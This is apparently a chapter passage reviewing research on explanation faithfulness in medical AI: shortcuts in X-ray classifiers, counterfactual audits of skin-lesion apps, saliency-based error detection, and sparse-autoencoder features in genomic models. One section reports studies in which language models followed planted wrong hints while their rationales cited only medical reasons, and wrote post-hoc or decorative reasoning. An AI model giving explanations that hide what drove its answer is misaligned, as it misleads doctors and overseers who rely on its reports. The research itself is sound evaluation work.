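A real case closely resembles the hospital marker example. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent of the NIH radiographs.

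A network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an area under the curve of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places. This area is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random X-ray without it. The area fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, and was also lower on those from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) and NIH alone (0.733).

The combined figure is so high because the test mixes films from both hospitals, and recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia films in the two collections but only 20 percent of the films without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the patient and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film therefore achieves an area under the ROC curve of 0.861.

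To check whether networks exploit this, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent. When both sites had the same rate, the area under the curve was 0.739 on new films from those sites and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the area rose to 0.899 on new films from those sites but fell to 0.641 on films from Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, and the researchers obtained it without an explanation method.

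Zech and colleagues made heat maps for a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital, so the maps show which parts of a film can identify its hospital but not what the pneumonia network used. The maps often highlighted the metal markers in the corner of the film. However, on an average NIH film, about 36 of the map's 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty, so covering the marker would not have removed the shortcut.

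Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency films from its inpatient films every time. The researchers found out why only by looking through the films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films had an inverted colour scheme.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 classifiers

Heat maps were more useful in an investigation of COVID-19 classifiers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that many groups had published early in the pandemic. The COVID-19 radiographs came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and those without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

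The COVID-19 network did well on held-out chest X-rays but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks and stricter labels did not close the gap. The researchers saw the drop first and then looked for the shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The researchers used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the film, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to make COVID-19-negative films look positive, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed side markers and altered the image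 borders.

They then edited films by hand to test these suspicions. Swapping the side markers between one COVID-19-positive film and one negative film raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold in the negative film and cut them by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another film, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to lie in the COVID-19 films, raised the odds about 700-fold.

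The strongest argument for using explanations to debug a network is that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between X-rays with and without COVID-19 in both the original and the Spanish data, so a network that used position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. Zech and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a network might detect the tube instead of the trapped air. It could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A heat map that highlighted the tube would give developers a reason to test the network on X-rays without one.

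DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This conclusion goes a little beyond their measurements, because they showed that some shortcuts carry over between datasets but did not show how much of the remaining accuracy depended on those shortcuts.

Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before anyone explains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates films with COVID-19 from films without it. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a public collection, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals.

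### Altered images of skin lesions

A heat map shows where a network is sensitive, so it doesn't help much when the fault is a pink tint over the whole photograph. An alternative is a counterfactual image, a realistic copy of the original that a generative network has altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes.

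For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to produce a more benign and a more malignant version of the same photograph. They designed the training to discourage changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of image pairs, without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they noticed.

The most common difference was lesion darkness, which dermatologists also use. In most pairs the lesion was darker in one version, and nearly every classifier rated the darker version as more likely to be malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin lens), which its training data did not include. But the background skin also changed. Hair, brown spots, skin texture and pinkness influenced some of the classifiers, sometimes in opposite directions.

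The researchers checked the effect of pinkness directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images, which software can do without changing anything else. DeepDerm, a classifier from academic research, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. Both results matched the counterfactuals. The researchers had no reliable way to edit most of the other features alone, so the evidence for those is weaker.

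None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which were not in their training data. This external test showed that the classifiers were unreliable, and the counterfactuals suggested possible reasons. For example, darker background skin pushed all five towards "malignant" on ordinary photographs, which might help explain poor results on dark skin. However, the counterfactuals could not separate skin tone from lighting, and the dermatologists could only report differences they could see and describe.

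*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports retinal counterfactuals that eye specialists could hardly distinguish from real scans, but a counterfactual can look realistic without being faithful to the classifier.

### When nobody knows what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a fault when they made their COVID-19 maps, but a hospital engineer checking a new network may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the second situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately building faults into networks.

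They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade arthritis from knee radiographs and name dog breeds. To create a faulty network, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one chosen class. They then added the signal to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the chosen class. They considered a network faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and class.

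Attribution maps of the faulty networks highlighted the tag when it was present. For hand radiographs, the maps' average similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

Maps of films without the tag gave no clear sign of the fault. This doesn't make them unfaithful, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The maps from faulty and normal networks did differ, and their similarity was weak by the researchers' own guide for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39 for hand radiographs). But two normal networks might also produce different maps, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. Even so, an engineer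 could not tell which of two networks is at fault just because their maps differ.

False alarms were also common, as maps of the normal networks often highlighted the tag too. Some of these may not be errors, because a network counted as normal if its predicted class rarely switched, even if the tag moved its scores a little.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. When the user tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the network used the tag.

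Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). "Similar training images" means a method that lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

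| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Similar training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues consider the explanations ineffective without a warning, which seems slightly too harsh. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for the faulty network from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the normal one, so some participants probably noticed something wrong. Still, a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the network, and most people find dog breeds easier to judge than radiographs.

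### Flagging one wrong prediction

A saliency map that exposes a shortcut may not help identify individual errors. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays because each carries the busier hospital's marker, and 70 of those patients do have pneumonia. A faithful map highlights the marker on all 100 X-rays. A developer who looks through the maps will find the shortcut but can't tell from them which 30 predictions are wrong.

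A faithful map can also look sensible when the prediction is wrong, as with the old scar in the hospital marker example.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how well maps identify errors in practice. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH radiographs and tested both on 25,554 films from three sources: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of a film with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per network. The researchers called each prediction that a finding was present a flag. Between 47 and 66 percent of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the source.

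The Grad-CAM maps were fairly poor at locating disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, the map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8 percent of the time.

An automatic warning system can't use this measure, since nobody has outlined the disease on a new patient's film. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used software to outline the chest and calculated each map's anatomical enrichment:

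E = (share of the map's brightness inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80 percent of the brightness, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an E of 1.

They then measured how well a score separates correct flags from wrong ones, again with an area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the four made-up flags below, the margin is how far the network's output is above its threshold for calling the finding present.

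| Flag | Enrichment | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Correct | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Pairing each correct flag with each wrong one gives four pairs. The correct flag has the higher enrichment in two of them (0.5) and the higher margin in three (0.75). In this example, the network's confidence helps identify errors but enrichment does not.

Before the analysis, the researchers specified three hypotheses:

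1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps of wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps of correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network when each finding was examined separately. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and did not become more concentrated for any. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others.

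The next table gives the results for the other two hypotheses. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that uses both the margin and how closely the network's outputs for a film match those for its mirror image. The researchers fitted this detector on NIH data.

| Network and source | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
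| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin was still more informative. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any of the three sources.

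In Hanoi, using map concentration made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the relationship between concentration and errors had reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps more often accompanied correct flags. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change for this network, so Grad-CAM was not the cause. The transformer did not show this reversal.

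Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of about 1.9 and maps for a pneumothorax about 1.5, whether the flag is right or wrong. If one hospital's heart flags are mostly wrong and its pneumothorax flags mostly right, high enrichment will seem to indicate an error. At a hospital where the opposite is true, it will seem to indicate a correct prediction. Enrichment would not help distinguish right heart flags from wrong ones at either hospital. This explanation fits the data from both the NIH and Hanoi, where enrichment was close to chance at separating right from wrong flags within individual findings.

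Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of summarising a map, which was enrichment. Enrichment treats all parts of the chest alike, so a map centred on the wrong lung can score as high as one centred on the disease. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but the study did not test readers. The study also had few obviously misplaced maps to detect, because fewer than 3 percent of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1.

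The researchers also refitted the detector with labelled cases from each hospital. Enrichment still didn't improve detection of wrong flags, but it helped somewhat in detecting findings the networks had missed, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three comparisons. Chapagai and colleagues think hospitals should instead use such cases to reset the network's thresholds. With its NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected 42 percent of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but less than 1 percent at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films well.

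## Do language models' written explanations report what drove a medical answer?

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis can also ask for its reasons, and the reply will read much like a colleague's explanation. Unlike an attribution, this written explanation, or rationale, is more model output. The model generates it a word or part of a word at a time, just as it generates the diagnosis, and nothing forces the text to match the computation behind the diagnosis. The model may give the standard textbook reasons for a diagnosis regardless of what led to it.

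Some models write their reasoning before the answer, as a chain of thought. This text becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often see only a summary of the chain, possibly written by a smaller model.

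### Removing a fact and asking again

The usual test resembles in silico mutagenesis, but changes a clinical fact instead of a DNA base. If the rationale cites the patient's fever, the researcher removes the fever from the question and checks whether the model's answer changes. A rationale can fail by citing a fact that made no difference or by leaving out one that did.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this test into a score. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and to rewrite the question without each one. They then collected 50 responses to every version, because a model's answers vary between runs. The effect of removing a concept is

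effect = Σ q(y) × log [q(y) / p(y)]

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) is its probability after the removal. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model initially gives one of them 90 percent of the time. If the removal lowers this to 80 percent, the effect is 0.04, and if it lowers it to 50 percent, the effect is 0.51.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it as a reason. On 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These models are now old, and the uncertainty is too large to rank them. Claude's 90 percent interval, for example, runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

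One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. It asks for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude:

| Concept removed | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

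The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. However, the sentence that describes the patient as alert also describes her as anorexic, so a careless edit could have removed an important clue. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's edits sometimes contained errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

### A newborn with a heart defect

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler score on 150 MedQA questions and six models. Each model answered a question and cited about five clinical concepts. The researchers removed each concept's mention from the question and asked again:

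score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

By this test, only 23.3 percent of the cited concepts were necessary.

Their worked example is a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and gave DiGeorge syndrome (caused by a chromosome deletion) as the diagnosis.

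| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Is it a fact about the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Yes |
| Heart defect | Changed | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Yes |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | No, it is the model's diagnosis |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | No, it restates the chosen answer |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.6. But the last two concepts are conclusions, and it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted from the case description to remove them. Of the three facts about the baby and mother, only the heart defect changed the answer when removed.

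Even that result is uncertain, because the model's answer to this question was unstable. When the researchers reworded the question three times without changing its clinical content, the answer changed once. They did this for every question, which provides a useful control for the main result:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
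| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For only three of the six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer clearly more often than rewording the question did. Rewording alters the whole question, so it may affect a model's answer more than deleting one phrase does. Still, some of the concepts that Bolla and colleagues count as necessary may appear so because the models' answers are unstable.

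### Why correct answers score lower

The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts, then rationalise them.

Redundant evidence could produce the same pattern without any shortcut, as when either of two motifs was enough for binding. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis 2 points for each of five findings, chooses the diagnosis with the most points, and lists all five findings in its explanation. In an easy case, the nearest rival has 4 points. Removing any one finding lowers the total from 10 to 8, so the answer stays the same and the explanation scores 0 out of 5. In a hard case, the rival has 9 points, so removing any one finding changes the answer and the explanation scores 5 out of 5. The explanation is equally faithful in both cases because the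 model used all five findings each time.

Models get hard questions wrong more often, which would give incorrect answers a higher average score. Consistent with this, MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard. Scores were also lower when a model answered more consistently across runs (a correlation of −0.47), as expected if both redundancy and instability affect the score. Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their study's limitations.

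Removing several cited findings at once would be a better test. If the answer stayed the same when all five were removed, redundancy among them could not be the reason.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) offer some experimental support for the redundancy account. They deleted one sentence at a time from models' written reasoning about short artificial texts. For three models, a deletion changed the answer 3 to 18 percent of the time when the text contained a single cue, and 28 to 35 percent when its cues conflicted.

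They nevertheless reject redundancy as an explanation for very low rates. They argue that a model with k independent routes to an answer should show a rate of up to 1/k, so a rate of 0.1 percent would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. This is a mistake, because two routes that are each sufficient already bring the rate down to zero.

The 23.3 percent is therefore not the share of reasons that were true. The study still supports the narrower claim that a correct or consistent answer does not show that any particular cited fact was needed for it. The study also found that pairs of models agreed on 81 percent of answers but shared only 8.8 percent of cited concepts. This gap is harder to interpret because a single model's repeated explanations shared only about 3 to 14 percent, so differences in wording may account for much of it.

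### What the explanation leaves out

If an explanation omits something that changed the answer, redundancy does not justify the omission. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested for such omissions in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 100 MedQA questions, each with an added hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

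GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it just as readily. The researchers detected mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. These results are still stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the low scores for cited facts, because the hint changed the answers and most explanations gave only medical reasons.

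In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that each reasoning step quoted. About 10 percent of these removals changed the answer, which they rightly call a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

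Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made larger edits to medical questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "acute" to "chronic", or the patient's age or sex. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 percent of cases. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic kind, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute kind.

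That example is a clear failure, but many of the others may not be. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, and a sound explanation need not mention the patient's sex if it is irrelevant. Cases where the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit are more worrying. These made up about 17 percent, calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

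Medical training did not solve the problem. Three of the four medically tuned models in the main group left the edit unmentioned and the answer unchanged at rates between 68 and 96 percent, much like the general models. The fourth, Meditron-7B, had a rate of 26 percent, but mainly because it often changed its answer without mentioning the edit in its reasoning.

### Predicting the next answer

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Three of its seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence.

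A second model saw a patient's details, the first model's answer, and another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. It predicted the first model's answer for the new record, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a gain of 0.35 as a fraction of the possible improvement. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The average gain was highest on the diabetes data, at 0.43.

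This is compatible with the low scores in the removal tests. In the points example, a list of the five findings would help predict what happens to a patient who has only one of them, even though no single finding was necessary.

But most of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. Models may judge such records in similar ways, so one model's reasons also fit another's behaviour. The small advantage of a model's own explanations, which appeared in all five model families, is the best evidence here that an explanation contains information specific to the model that wrote it.

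Some explanations were also misleading. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote the explanation, all five predicting models were wrong after reading it, though some of those predictions would probably have been wrong without it.

### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought can influence the answer, but often it doesn't. Xu and colleagues shortened or altered models' chains and had the models continue from the edited versions. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again from scratch. But when the researchers also asked nine of the models to answer without a chain, they typically did about as well.

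Xu and colleagues call such chains "decorative". This is a weaker criticism than "unfaithful", because a chain can be unnecessary for reaching the answer and still accurately describe what the model relied on.

In some cases, the model's answer is set before it starts writing its chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal activity that predicted the coming answer, and shifting the activity along that pattern changed the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it wrote either false premises that supported the answer or true premises from which the answer did not follow.

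Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning first makes explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others, but that work used only one kind of hint on a general-knowledge exam. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found no improvement from putting the explanation before the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations only slightly more useful for prediction, and GPT-5.2's no more useful. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanation meant for users was more useful than the full reasoning chain, which was about five times as long.

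How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning probably varies with the task as well as the order. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted single sentences from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini, its answer changed 88 percent of the time on mathematics problems but only 24 percent of the time on MedQA. For Claude Opus 4.6, the MedQA figure was below 2 percent. A model can often answer an exam question by recognizing a familiar cluster of symptoms, but it usually needs the intermediate results to do arithmetic.

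## Are internal features or interpretable-by-design models more faithful?

Attributions and written rationales describe a network from the outside. To get closer to the computation, researchers have either searched the network's internal activity for features that correspond to biological concepts or built models simple enough to read. A readable model gives an exact account of its final calculation, which a labelled feature can't do, but the inputs to that calculation often come from a network that nobody can read.

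### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activity. Geneformer, a model trained on gene expression in about 30 million single cells, has 1,152 numbers per layer for each gene in a cell. Each number may respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list.

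A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one on every layer of Geneformer and of scGPT, another single-cell model. For activity x in Geneformer, the calculation is

h = W_enc(x − μ) + b
z = h with all but its 32 largest values set to zero
x̂ = W_dec z + μ

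where μ is the average activity. The encoder (the first line) scores 4,608 possible features, and the second line makes the result sparse. The decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the 32 remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², and uses no biological labels.

A low loss doesn't prove that the features are the ones the network uses. Suppose the activity is (3.6, 0.8), μ is zero, and the possible directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + C and 3.6A + 0.8B rebuild the activity perfectly with two features. If the network's later layers respond to A and C, the version with B is wrong even though its loss is also zero.

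Training an autoencoder on many inputs narrows the choice of features but may not settle it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which Kendiukhov's atlas uses, recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder may therefore miss a rare cell state that a biologist is looking for.

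### How a feature gets its label

Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and checked whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases more than chance would predict. By this test, 52.4 percent of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0 percent of scGPT's 24,527 matched at least one group.

These labels are fairly loose. Feature F3717 in Geneformer's earliest layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes of dividing cells, and the atlas labels it "cell cycle". A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), gives the label "DNA repair" to what appears to be the same feature. The two processes share many genes, so both labels could be correct, but they would suggest different experiments.

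For DNA models, researchers can compare the positions where a feature is active with annotated elements of a genome. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is active at 100 positions, 80 of them inside known viral DNA, and the genome has 160 viral positions, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Language models can also propose labels. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features for one protein model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also turns each proposed label into a prediction that could prove false.

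Even a label that accurately predicts when a feature is active on new data shows only a correlation. A feature labeled "GATA1 motif" might activate whenever a sequence contains that motif, yet have no effect on the prediction because the network's later layers don't use it. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about research on single-cell models, where most work has studied what the models represent instead of what their predictions depend on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example from a language model in which a more strongly associated feature did not have a larger effect on the output.

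Researchers can directly test whether a feature affects a model's output by setting the feature's score to zero, running the remaining layers on the altered activity and measuring the change in the output. Raising the score instead, known as steering, tests whether the output moves in the direction that the feature's label implies.

Passing such tests is still not conclusive. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model's answers. One of the three designs was less random than this suggests, because it kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. The same comparison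 would still be useful for biological atlases, because it would show how many features of a largely random autoencoder also get convincing labels.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model that was trained on 9 trillion bases from all domains of life and can process a million bases at once. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Nature, 2026) reports features in the model associated with categories it had not been given: boundaries between exons and introns (the coding and non-coding stretches of a gene), transcription factor binding sites, elements of protein structure, and prophages (viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA).

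The interpretability company Goodfire trained the autoencoder on an even mix of prokaryotic and eukaryotic genomes, according to its *Interpreting Evo 2*. The team focused on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. This is a sensible way to find useful features, but it favours those biologists already recognise, so the published examples don't show what a typical feature looks like. The autoencoder was also a BatchTopK model, one of the kinds that recovered few true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Goodfire described its attempts to steer Evo 2 as early work.

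*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost only inside prophages, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its predictions averaged 0.636. A classifier that used all of Evo 2's activity scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. These scores are slightly conservative because the researchers found 22 likely prophages missing from the reference list.

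The feature therefore carries information about prophages in genomes outside the original examples, which supports its label as a statement about biology. This doesn't show whether Evo 2 relies on the feature when it predicts DNA; testing that would require an intervention.

### Switching off features in Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov's atlas does include interventions. For 50 well-labelled Geneformer features, the study set each feature to zero in 200 cells and calculated

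specificity = |change in output for genes covered by the label| / |change for other genes|

If switching off a "DNA repair" feature changes the output by 0.12 for repair genes and 0.05 for others, its specificity is the ratio of the two, 2.4. The median specificity was 2.36, and 60 percent of the features exceeded 2. One feature reached 114.5, although a ratio can be that large just because its denominator is tiny.

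These features clearly affect Geneformer's output, but the test itself may produce some of the specificity. The autoencoder scores each gene in a cell separately, and each feature's label comes from the genes on which it is most active. Zeroing the feature changes the model's internal activations for those genes, so their outputs should change most whatever the feature represents. A useful control would change these activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction. If specificity stayed near 2, the feature's own direction would not explain it.

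In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98 and none of 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to proxy expression values. The original values were lost in an earlier step, so the test gave every gene an expression of 1.0. Real cells don't express every gene equally, and features that depend on expression may hardly have been active. The result is therefore weak evidence against scGPT's features, but their labels still lack support from intervention. Repeating the test with real expression values would help determine whether the features are specific.

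Intervening on one feature at a time also misses combined effects, as single deletions did in the two-motif example. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Symbolic XAI, which scores groups of genes as well as single genes, to explain how classifiers built on scGPT and a second model told closely related blood cells apart. Marker genes shared by two cell types had almost no relevance alone and became informative mainly through interactions with other genes. Testing one feature at a time may similarly understate the importance of a feature that works only with others.

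### From the model's circuits to the cell

The atlas then compared Geneformer's features with experiments that reduce the activity of one gene in living cells. For 92 of 100 genes, cells with the gene suppressed differed from normal cells in at least one feature, which is not very surprising, since the model received the altered cells' expression as input. Suppressing a transcription factor produced feature changes that matched the genes it is known to regulate for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the autoencoder on more tissues raised this to 5.

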